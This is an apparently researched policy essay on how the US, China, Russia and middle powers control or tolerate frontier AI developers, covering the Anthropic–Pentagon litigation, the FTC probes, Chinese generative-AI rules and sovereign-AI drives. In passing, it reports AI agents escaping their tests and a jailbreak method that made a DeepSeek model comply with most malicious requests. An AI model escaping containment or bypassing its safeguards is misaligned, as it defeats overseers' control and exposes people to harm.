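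On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

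The government wanted Anthropic's newest model even while it fought the company in court. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss collaborating on Mythos. Around the same time, news reports said that the National Security Agency, the American electronic espionage agency, had begun to deploy Mythos. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. It also suggests that the government could replace Claude for ordinary work but could not easily do without the company that led in this field.

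### Limits that companies set for themselves

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating AI developers by the end of September 2026. It is looking for unfair or deceptive practices and possible harm to consumers, and its investigations can lead to fines, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In mid-October, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their tests, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic.

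Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC asked both companies for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing material, and information on privacy policies. The agency reportedly also plans to question their top executives. The government was seeking to limit the companies, but consumer law works best against a company that misleads customers about its product's safety. It is less clear what the FTC could do about a company that openly builds something dangerous, or one whose systems harm a foreign government.

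On 29 September, as the FTC investigation was becoming public, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House to sign an accord on AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic made these safety commitments four days after losing to the Pentagon in court.

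The accord sets limits that the companies have to enforce on themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary, and Trump said the agreement was "morally" binding. External auditors could still help if they catch problems that a company has missed or hidden. But a company close to a decisive lead would have the most to gain by ignoring the accord, and a moral obligation would give the government no legal way to stop it.

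Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Clayton in charge. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), he had ordered government agencies five days earlier to use the term in most official documents.

Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes Trump as saying the task force will coordinate the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and will protect Americans' interests. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, so its report is due in early February 2027. It is also expected to examine how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

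In his instructions, Trump mainly wants the companies to serve the country by maintaining its lead. The force might recommend limits, but its members' roles could conflict. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic while helping keep American AI ahead. Michael wrote the memo against Anthropic. Scott Kupor, who manages the federal workforce, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen has written against AI safety regulation.

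In these four episodes, the government came closest to seeking control when it wanted to use a company's product in its own way. When the concern was public safety, it investigated under existing law, made a voluntary agreement and requested a report. This is roughly how a government would be expected to act if it feared losing a race more than it feared its own companies. But the government may just have been slower to act on the newer problem, since the Pentagon dispute began in 2025 and the worst agent incidents came in the summer of 2026.

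### Why Washington accepts an American lead

The US government can tax, sue, investigate or stop buying from an American company, but it can do very little to a Chinese one except deny it American technology, such as through chip controls. An American lead in AI also strengthens the US military, at least while the leading company is willing to sell to it. Officials can therefore be wary of a domestic company and still want it to beat its Chinese competitors.

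This preference appeared in official advice before Trump returned to office. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The state ran the original project itself, but this one would give long contracts and public money to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, making the government more dependent on them.

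A project that used public money and secrecy to concentrate the best AI in one place could also make a coup easier, because its managers and the president would have the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. Competition between several companies is less orderly, but it makes it harder for any one group to gain exclusive access to the most capable systems.

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan relies more on the market. It aims to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and extend American influence abroad. One of its goals is to export the "American AI technology stack", meaning the chips, models and software that customers use together. Under this policy, an American company's foreign sales count as a national success. The export goal doesn't favour any one American company, and as long as several compete, a national lead doesn't give any of them a monopoly.

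Anthropic's May 2026 paper gives the fullest argument for treating the United States and China differently. It argues that the political system in which the best AI is developed will shape the rules for its use. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove this limit. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure.

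The paper also argues that a close race between two countries undermines safety, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic concludes that a large American lead would leave more room for caution and make safety talks with China more productive. As evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, it cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. It also cites a CAISI test in which a common method of bypassing safeguards made a DeepSeek model comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

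Anthropic has a commercial interest in weakening its Chinese competitors, and the faster adoption of AI in democracies that it recommends would also bring it customers. These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

The paper's point about repression is persuasive, but it applies in Washington as well as in Beijing. If AI removes a ruler's dependence on soldiers and officials, democracies are also at risk, which is why Davidson and colleagues worry about coups there. Anthropic seems to accept this. In January 2026 Amodei called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and the company's quarrel with the Pentagon was partly about where to draw one. But the paper also says that democratically elected governments should be responsible for AI's rules, and Hegseth could have quoted that principle against Anthropic. A company that takes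 both positions needs legislators to write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so that it does not have to impose them by contract.

The claim that a lead makes caution easier is also uncertain. A company 18 months ahead could spend six months on testing without losing its lead. But Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough to slow down. American companies also compete with one another, so a wide lead over China would not reduce the pressure that OpenAI puts on Anthropic.

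### Whether companies sold Washington the race

Some critics think technology companies and investors did much to create the American belief in a race with China, because they profit from it. Transformer's article, which draws on a paper its author co-wrote, traces this belief to 2017, when China announced a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon used the plan to argue against regulation and for military contracts.

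Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, who later wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks, were two of the most active promoters. Wang's company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. He told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 he said in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war". Schmidt chaired a national commission that included many industry insiders and called in 2021 for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

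Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI. Shortly afterwards he started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. If governments and companies follow his advice to build more of these, his investors should profit.

None of this shows that the promoters were insincere, and Transformer accepts that some of them have legitimate concerns. Someone who expects AGI soon might well both warn the government and invest accordingly. The article also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has close links with Anthropic and has funded research groups that the article describes as shaping the Biden administration's policy on China. The article criticises that circle too, so the funding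 is not an obvious reason to distrust it.

The critique is strongest against the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence, which has little evidence behind it so far. It is weaker against the claim that the two countries compete at all, because Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American leaders and sell models to the Chinese armed forces. The danger is that the exaggerated claim becomes true, because Chinese officials who hear for years that America must win no matter what may decide they need a crash programme as well.

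American officials and companies have also used the idea of an AI race to justify very different policies. The Biden administration used it to justify strict controls on chip exports, and the Trump administration has used it to justify looser rules for American companies. Nvidia and Anthropic, which take opposite sides on chip controls, each say the policy they favor would keep America ahead.

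## Why authoritarian governments keep AI developers under political control

The Chinese Communist Party wants its country's AI companies to catch up with American ones, but it also has to worry that they could weaken its hold on power. Political scientists call that hold "regime security", to distinguish it from the safety of the country. A technology that made China richer and better defended could still make the Party easier to overthrow, for example by helping its opponents to organise.

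The danger may come from people the state made powerful. In June 2023 Wagner, a private military company that the Russian government had paid and armed, seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and sent a column towards Moscow. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, called off the mutiny within a day. An AI developer lacks Wagner's weapons, but it may hold data on hundreds of millions of people, and a faction inside the government could use the developer's tools against the leader. Even a chatbot with no political purpose could weaken censorship by answering questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

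Rulers also have strong reasons to want AI. It can bring economic growth, which helps an unelected government justify its rule, and it can monitor more people than police officers can. Rulers therefore have to decide how much of the technology to allow and who may control it.

### Which rulers block a useful technology

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that rulers may block a technology that would make the country richer because they might lose power and be unable to tax the gains. New technology can enrich rival groups or create unrest in places that used to be quiet. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect. In their view, rulers fear losing power more than losing any particular income, because a group that kept its power could always take a share of the new wealth.

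In their model, a ruler first adopts or blocks a technology that multiplies national output by α. The people then decide whether to replace him. Two other numbers matter:

- μ is the ruler's built-in advantage over challengers. At 0 he has none, and at 0.5 a ruler who adopts the technology cannot lose power.
- γ is how many times larger that advantage is if he blocks the technology and leaves society as it was.

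A ruler who adopts keeps power with probability ½ + μ. One who blocks keeps it with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1), where the last term reflects what the people could gain by choosing a new ruler who would adopt. (Both probabilities stay between 0 and 1.) He adopts if

α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

In an invented example, the technology raises output by 20% (α = 1.2) and blocking it triples the ruler's advantage (γ = 3). In the table, secure rule over the old economy is worth 1.

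| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strong competition) | 0.60 | 0.30 | Adopts |
| 0.2 (some advantage) | 0.84 | 0.90 | Blocks |
| 0.5 (secure) | 1.20 | 1.00 | Adopts |

A ruler who faces strong competition adopts new technology because the people would probably replace him if he didn't. A secure ruler adopts it because he has nothing to fear. A ruler between these extremes blocks it because he has an advantage worth protecting and could still lose it. With these numbers, the ruler does better by blocking when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.33.

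A foreign threat can lead a ruler to adopt a technology he would otherwise block. Suppose a stronger neighbour may invade, and the ruler in the middle has a 50% chance of escaping an invasion without the technology and a 60% chance with it. Blocking is now worth 0.45 to him and adopting 0.50, so he adopts. Benefits of office that do not grow with the economy, such as feudal estates, make blocking more attractive. A ruler with μ = 0.15 would normally adopt, because adopting is worth 0.78 and blocking 0.75. If such benefits are worth as much to him as the tax revenue of the old economy, blocking is worth 1.50 and adopting 1.43, so he blocks.

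Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the nineteenth century, though they call their interpretations speculative. In their account, the British aristocracy was secure enough to let industry grow, while the Russian tsars were less secure and at first opposed even railways. The tsars changed course after losing the Crimean War, and unrest in the new industrial cities contributed to the revolution of 1905, so their fear had some basis. Because nobody can measure a ruler's security (μ) in advance, it is tempting to infer it afterward from whether the ruler adopted or blocked a technology.

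The Chinese leadership today looks secure and faces a powerful foreign rival, and the model predicts adoption for both reasons. But a ruler in the model can only adopt a technology or block it. A real government can also adopt it and try to limit the upheaval it causes, through tools such as censorship, licences or a seat on a company's board. This amounts to lowering γ. In the example, the ruler in the middle would adopt if γ were 2 instead of 3, even without a foreign threat.

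### How police surveillance helps the regime and the companies

Some kinds of AI may make a ruler more secure. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in Chinese facial recognition and asked whether police contracts made the companies that develop it more innovative.

The study combined three sets of records. A database of news reports supplied 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The Ministry of Finance's procurement database contained almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. Software registrations showed what 7,837 facial-recognition firms had developed. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

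Places with more unrest might buy more AI for other reasons, such as faster economic growth. Beraja and colleagues therefore followed each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, over time and allowed for differences in income, population and government revenue. They also separately examined unrest predicted from local weather on days when other parts of China had protests, because rain or thunder can affect whether a crowd gathers but gives police little direct reason to buy software.

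| Relationship | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Unrest and police purchases of AI | One standard deviation more unrest led to 0.20 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter, or 0.35 to 0.38 in the weather-based estimates |
| Police AI and later unrest | One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of protest-prone weather by about a quarter |
| Police AI combined with cameras | The same increase in both reduced that effect by about half |
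| Police contracts and innovation | About 10 more software products per firm, or 49%, within two years of a first contract that followed unrest |
| Police contracts and exports | Firms became about three times as likely to start exporting |

AI that schools, hospitals and banks bought did not reduce unrest, which suggests that the police systems did. Adding cameras without AI did not reduce it either. After buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. The contracted firms also developed more commercial software, and other AI firms did not seem to suffer.

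The evidence that unrest leads to police purchases is strong, but the size of the effect is less certain because the weather-based method involves random draws. When Beraja and colleagues repeated it with 100 different starting points, the median estimate was 0.24, well below the headline figures. They also had to infer the political motive from the timing of each contract. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry, and they note that most of the new products were small advances.

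The study covers facial recognition in the years before modern chatbots. Camera systems supply information to the police, while language models supply it to the public, so the same government may want as much facial recognition as possible and still be wary of language models. Facial-recognition firms also relied on the state for data and income, which made them easy to control, whereas China's largest internet companies had hundreds of millions of customers of their own.

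### The halted Ant sale and the measures that followed

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators and compared its banks to pawnshops. He controlled Ant Group, whose Alipay app handled payments for about a billion people. Ant was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi Jinping personally made the decision.

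The government then acted against many other technology firms. It fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. It removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores days after the company listed in New York, and barred tutoring companies from teaching school subjects for profit. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a board seat. The stake was too small to bring in much money, but the seat let the state follow the company's decisions directly.

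Regime security is only part of the explanation. Ant arranged an enormous number of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had defaulted. Any competent regulator might have worried about that. Governments elsewhere also investigated technology companies for abusing their size. The timing is harder to explain on financial grounds, because regulators had approved the share sale only weeks before Ma's speech. No court or legislature blocked the reversal, and Ma did not challenge it in public.

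The pressure later eased. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and regulators fined the company that July, which investors took as the end of the campaign. In February 2025 Xi invited both Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, to a meeting he hosted for private business leaders. DeepSeek had just become famous for its R1 model. One explanation, based on Acemoglu and Robinson's model, is that American pressure on Chinese technology made the companies more valuable to the state. But slow growth and a long fall in technology shares would have been reason enough to ease the pressure. By then, Ma also posed much less of a challenge than he had in 2020.

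### What Chinese AI may say

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state. A developer whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering it to the public.

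A technical standard from February 2024 tells developers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden ones, but no more than 5% of those on a second list, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes. To meet the standard, a model therefore has to discuss approved political subjects in an approved way rather than avoid politics altogether.

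The government left the industry considerable freedom in other respects. The rules do not apply to research, or to tools that a company uses internally and does not offer to the Chinese public. The final version was also milder than an earlier draft, which would have made developers guarantee that their training data was true. These choices are roughly what one would expect from a government that wants the economic benefits of AI and mainly fears its effect on public opinion.

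China's rules on human-like AI, such as virtual companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly beforehand, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents. The draft rules, published in December 2025, would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to step in when someone showed signs of addiction. They also repeated the ban on content that endangers national security. Concern about addiction is common, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025. But an AI companion that people trust could also influence their politics, so the same rules can protect both users and the Party.

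### Keeping people and companies within reach

The Chinese government also tries to keep AI expertise in the country. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials apparently feared the travellers might reveal secrets, or Washington might detain one of them as leverage in negotiations. The Information, a technology publication, reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Neither measure came with a published rule, so it's hard to know how many people they affect.

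Foreign takeovers have met similar resistance. In December 2025 Meta announced it would buy Manus, a maker of AI agents whose founders had started it in China and later moved it to Singapore. Manus was evidently still subject to Chinese oversight despite the move. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on exporting technology and investing abroad.

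A government worried only about a rival's AI would have good reasons to restrict researchers' travel and the sale of AI companies abroad, since a researcher who emigrates takes knowledge to the rival. The United States restricts exports and foreign investment for comparable reasons. Restrictions like these become a tool of domestic control when officials can impose them informally on particular people, who have no independent court to appeal to. An entrepreneur who cannot easily leave the country or sell his company abroad has to stay on good terms with the Party.

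### Russia's fear of foreign models

Russia has no AI developer close to the leading American or Chinese companies, and the Kremlin already has firm control over the country's developers. The state controls Sberbank, which makes the GigaChat models. The other main developer, Yandex, sold its news service to a state-linked company in 2022, and its Dutch parent sold the whole Russian business to local investors in 2024. President Putin's speeches on AI are therefore mostly about foreign technology.

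In September 2017 Putin told students that the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world". He added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, according to Associated Press' *Putin* (2017). GantNews reported his promise that if Russia took the lead, it would share its technology with other countries, as it already did with nuclear technology. His opening remarks help to explain his concern. He told the students that some countries had far more people and better technology, so Russia had to make "qualitatively new advances" to preserve its sovereignty, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017).

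Putin gave up little by promising to share, because Russia was far from leading in AI. The nuclear comparison is also less generous than it sounds. Russia's state nuclear company builds reactors abroad and often supplies their fuel for decades, which leaves the customers dependent on Moscow.

By November 2023 Putin was talking more about what Russians might read. He called the dominance of foreign AI in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", the Associated Press reported, and objected to the Western ethics and public policy it reflected. The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Must Rival Dangerous Western AI* (2023) quotes his complaint that some Western models ignore Russian culture or even "cancel" it. A year later, the Education Ministry changed a patriotic lesson at short notice so that teenagers could study his remarks on sovereign AI, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities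 rush out new ‘patriotic’ lesson for high schoolers* (2024).

The policy became more specific in November 2025, when Putin called for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian models and warned that language models could influence the views of whole nations (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). He said Russia should rely "solely on our own technologies" in government, security and law enforcement, according to TASS's *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions — Putin* (2025). At a Kremlin meeting on AI and defence in April 2026, he wanted Russian developers to build and train their models without depending on foreign software libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026).

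One of the two reasons Putin has given for this is that a foreign supplier could switch off something Russia needs. He told an AI conference on 26 November 2026 that Russia must never again be in a position where someone presses a button and everything stops. Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026) quotes him recalling foreign partners who "simply left" and abandoned the businesses they had worked with. Many Western firms did leave after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Any government that depends on imported technology could share this fear, whatever its politics.

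His other reason is closer to regime security. In the same speech, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, he said that a model trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of people. He described Russian training data as a matter of "the sovereignty of our thinking and our values". Models do reflect the material and instructions that developers train them on, but a Russian model would influence its users in the same way, and the state could decide how. A domestic monopoly might be a greater threat than a foreign one to Russians who want a different view of the war in Ukraine.

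Full independence is also some way off. The Russian bank T-Bank built its T-pro model on Alibaba's Qwen. This suggests that Russian developers see a Chinese open-weight model as an acceptable starting point, perhaps because nobody can switch off a copy they already have.

Putin took back his most famous claim in the November speech. He said that the situation had changed "radically" since 2017, that owning the newest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority, and that a country also has to reorganise its economy and government to use it. This agrees with much of the research on whether being first would bring lasting dominance, but it also suits Putin because Russia won't be first.

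### China's case against a monopoly

China has a similar objection to American dominance, but it can offer other countries an alternative. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang warned at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries.

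The principle is reasonable, and many governments without frontier developers would agree with it. China would also gain from it. An organisation in Shanghai would give Beijing influence over AI standards, and a general rule against exclusive control would weaken the case for American chip controls. The Soviet Union likewise objected to a nuclear monopoly while it was behind, but kept its own bomb after building one.

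China's treatment of the technologies it dominates is a better guide to its views on exclusive control than its speeches are. In 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earth metals, which manufacturers worldwide need and which are refined mostly in China. This suggests that Beijing objects to exclusive control mainly when somebody else has it. But China was partly retaliating against American tariffs and export controls, so the licences don't prove how it would behave if it led in AI.

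Open-weight models are the most practical part of the Chinese alternative, and they do more to prevent a monopoly than anything in Li's speech. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. A ministry in Africa or Southeast Asia can run such a model on its own computers, and neither the US nor the Chinese government can take it away.

Chinese AI companies had their own reasons for releasing open models. In his 2024 interview, Liang said keeping a model closed would protect DeepSeek only briefly, and that openness helped it attract talented people. Open weights also suit companies that are short of chips, because customers supply the computing power. Alibaba gives away many of its Qwen models but kept the more powerful Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. If Chinese companies took the lead, they might well keep more of their best models closed.

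The Party gives up some control when a company publishes a model. The rules on socialist values cover services for the public in China, and foreigners can retrain a published model. In February 2025, Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Most users don't retrain the models they use. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. Putin's warning about foreign values also applies to these models.

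China is also trying to replace the American chips that its developers need. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that China must be self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips and basic software. In September the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia had designed for China. Reuters reported in November that data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese chips. These orders made the developers' work harder. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

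American chip controls gave Beijing a good reason to want its own supply. But regulators who turn away chips Washington is willing to sell are accepting weaker AI now for more independence later. The policy also makes developers more dependent on their own government, which influences who gets the limited supply of Huawei chips.

### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Chinese company leaders talk about AGI much as American ones do. Liang has said AGI is DeepSeek's goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate aim. The city of Beijing has had a policy to promote AGI since 2023, though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious goal.

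The national government's own plans are mainly about using AI. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields from factories to health care. A government can meet these targets with cheap, reliable models that are some way behind the best. Xi also stressed practical applications in his April speech. This emphasis matches Mazarr's account of what Chinese experts think, though Stokes sees AGI rising on Beijing's list of priorities.

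Leading Chinese engineers do not seem to expect to win an AI race soon. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He blamed a shortage of computing power, since Chinese companies need much of what they have just to serve their customers.

China's official emphasis on adoption does not settle whether the country is racing to build AGI. A government short of chips would emphasise adoption whatever it wanted, and it might keep a serious AGI project secret. How the government uses its scarce chips is better evidence. A country that expected AGI to decide its future within two or three years would probably buy every Nvidia chip it could get and concentrate them in one or two projects. Chinese regulators have discouraged some of those purchases, and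 half a dozen competing companies share the chips the country has.

On this evidence, several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, while the state supports them mainly for growth, military strength and independence from American suppliers. That could change quickly if the Politburo became convinced that AGI was near. It could then order the companies to pool their chips and staff, and they would find it hard to refuse. It would also have a domestic reason to step in, because a private company that reached AGI first would challenge the Party far more than Ant Group did.

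## Whether type of government or position in the race explains the difference

China's government keeps close control of its AI companies and calls on other countries to share AI, while the US government gives its companies more freedom and wants them to stay ahead. China's authoritarian government may explain the difference, but the fact that China is behind in the race may explain it just as well.

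If type of government explains the difference, rulers who face no competitive election would treat a powerful company as a possible rival and bring it under control early. Elected governments would tolerate such a company, partly because courts and voters limit what they can do to it. If position in the race matters instead, the leading country would defend its lead and the others would call for the AI to be shared, whatever their type of government.

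Both explanations could be right, since type of government is supposed to explain mainly how states behave at home, and position in the race mainly how they behave abroad. Middle powers offer the best test, because they include several democracies that are behind in AI and the authoritarian Gulf monarchies, which buy from American companies.

### Who signed the Paris declaration

At an international AI summit hosted by France in February 2025, about 60 governments and organisations signed a declaration that called for, among other things, avoiding market concentration. France, India, China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that American AI would remain the world's gold standard. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national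 security.

Type of government cannot explain this split, because there were democracies on both sides. Position in the race explains it better, since the leader, the United States, refused to sign, while most of the followers signed, with Britain as the exception. But the declaration was not binding, so signing it committed countries to little, and it also covered inclusion and sustainability, which the Trump administration had other reasons to dislike.

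### The European Union and France

At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, President Macron said that Europe did not want to be merely a customer of American and Chinese technology companies. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes what such dependence could mean in a world of AGI-makers and AGI-takers. The makers would decide who gets access and on what terms, and so influence how fast other economies grow.

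Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 publications and concluded that Europe is not ready for AGI, which they think could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. European developers' models were 6 to 12 months behind the best, and Europe had only about 5% of the world's AI compute. EU start-ups received about 6% of global investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024. Industrial electricity in the EU cost more than two and a half times as much as in the United States in 2023, and getting approval for a new data centre takes about four years.

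France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative at the Berlin summit to build models as good as the best, but had published no details by the end of that month. The European Commission also plans up to five "gigafactories", very large data centres with a combined total of about 500,000 advanced chips, for 2027–28. OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. Only about €7 billion of the €200 billion that the EU hopes to raise for AI is new public money.

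The main recommendation from Negele and colleagues is that the Commission order another report, within six months, on how to prepare for AGI. They argue that Europe might otherwise spend hundreds of billions of euros on data centres that a change in technology makes useless. That is reasonable, but a year after Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, reported to the Commission on Europe's competitiveness, the EU had fully carried out only 43 of his 383 recommendations.

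France is behind in AI, yet it treats its leading developer, Mistral, much as the US government treats American developers. In 2023, France argued for lighter rules on such companies in the EU's AI Act. This fits the idea that elected governments tolerate powerful companies, although Mistral is far too small to threaten the French state.

### Britain, India and the Gulf

In its AI plan of January 2025, the British government said that the country should be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". It has since set up a Sovereign AI Unit, with about £500 million to support British companies. But Google owns DeepMind, the best-known developer in Britain, and the government relies heavily on American investment. In September 2025 Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States, which the United States suspended that December in a trade dispute. British users kept their access to American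 models, but the suspension, like the end of nuclear cooperation in 1946, showed how much Britain's plans depend on American decisions.

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit. He said AI should be accessible to everyone, and that poorer countries lacked the compute, talent, data and money for it. In April 2025 his government chose Sarvam, an Indian start-up, to build a national model, and offered it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. At the speeds developers achieve in practice, that is enough computing power for a training run about eight times as large as the one for DeepSeek's R1.

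Elected politicians can also worry about the answers AI models give the public, as India's government did. In February 2024 Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer to a question about Modi, and a minister accused it of breaking Indian law. A week later the government told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models. It dropped the demand within about two weeks, after companies and investors complained. A Chinese developer has much less chance of getting such a rule withdrawn.

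The UAE rarely criticises American dominance of AI. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi has released its Falcon models openly since 2023, with the stated aim of widening access, but the government has tied its AI plans to American suppliers. G42, the country's main AI company, gave up Chinese equipment under American pressure. In May 2025 it agreed to build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Oracle are to run.

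G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In Saudi Arabia, the AI company Humain belongs to a state investment fund that the crown prince chairs. Neither country's rulers face an independent AI company that could rival them, as one would expect if authoritarian governments resist domestic rivals. But these rulers also control most other large industries in their countries, so their control of AI companies may have little to do with AI.

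| Government | Type | Position in AI | Objection to concentration | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and France | Market-oriented | Behind, allied with the United States | Dependence on American and Chinese companies | Frontier AI Initiative, announced by France and Germany in 2025 |
| Britain | Market-oriented | Behind, heavily dependent on the United States | Being only a "taker" of AI | Sovereign AI Unit, 2025 |
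| India | Market-oriented | Behind, allied with neither leader | Poorer countries lack the means to build AI | Public chips for Sarvam's national model, 2025 |
| UAE | Authoritarian | Behind, aligned with American suppliers | Seldom states one, but favours wide access | Agreement on the Abu Dhabi data centre, 2025 |

All four governments are behind in the AI race and want some capacity of their own, but they differ in how much they trust the United States to keep supplying them. Britain and the UAE have both accepted dependence on American technology, although one is a democracy and the other a monarchy. Relations with the United States therefore seem to affect a country's foreign policy on AI more than its type of government does.

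### What leverage the middle powers have

Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on machines from ASML, a Dutch company. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the chip's finest patterns. The laser in one of them has 457,329 parts. Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build similar machines and failed. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from delivering or repairing its machines, TSMC would struggle to make more chips for American companies.

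The threat would be hard to carry out. Negele and colleagues point out that ASML depends on its laser division in the United States and that American export rules cover its machines. Europe also relies on the United States for defence, energy and cloud computing. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls using this kind of leverage "economically suicidal", but thinks governments might try it if AI damages their countries badly enough. That would be a non-military preventive action, and Washington would have little experience in responding to it.

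The Netherlands, a democracy that leads in chip lithography through ASML, has blocked exports of the company's most advanced machines to China, much as Beijing restricts exports of the rare earths it dominates. This fits the explanation based on position in the race, but American pressure strongly influenced the Dutch decision.

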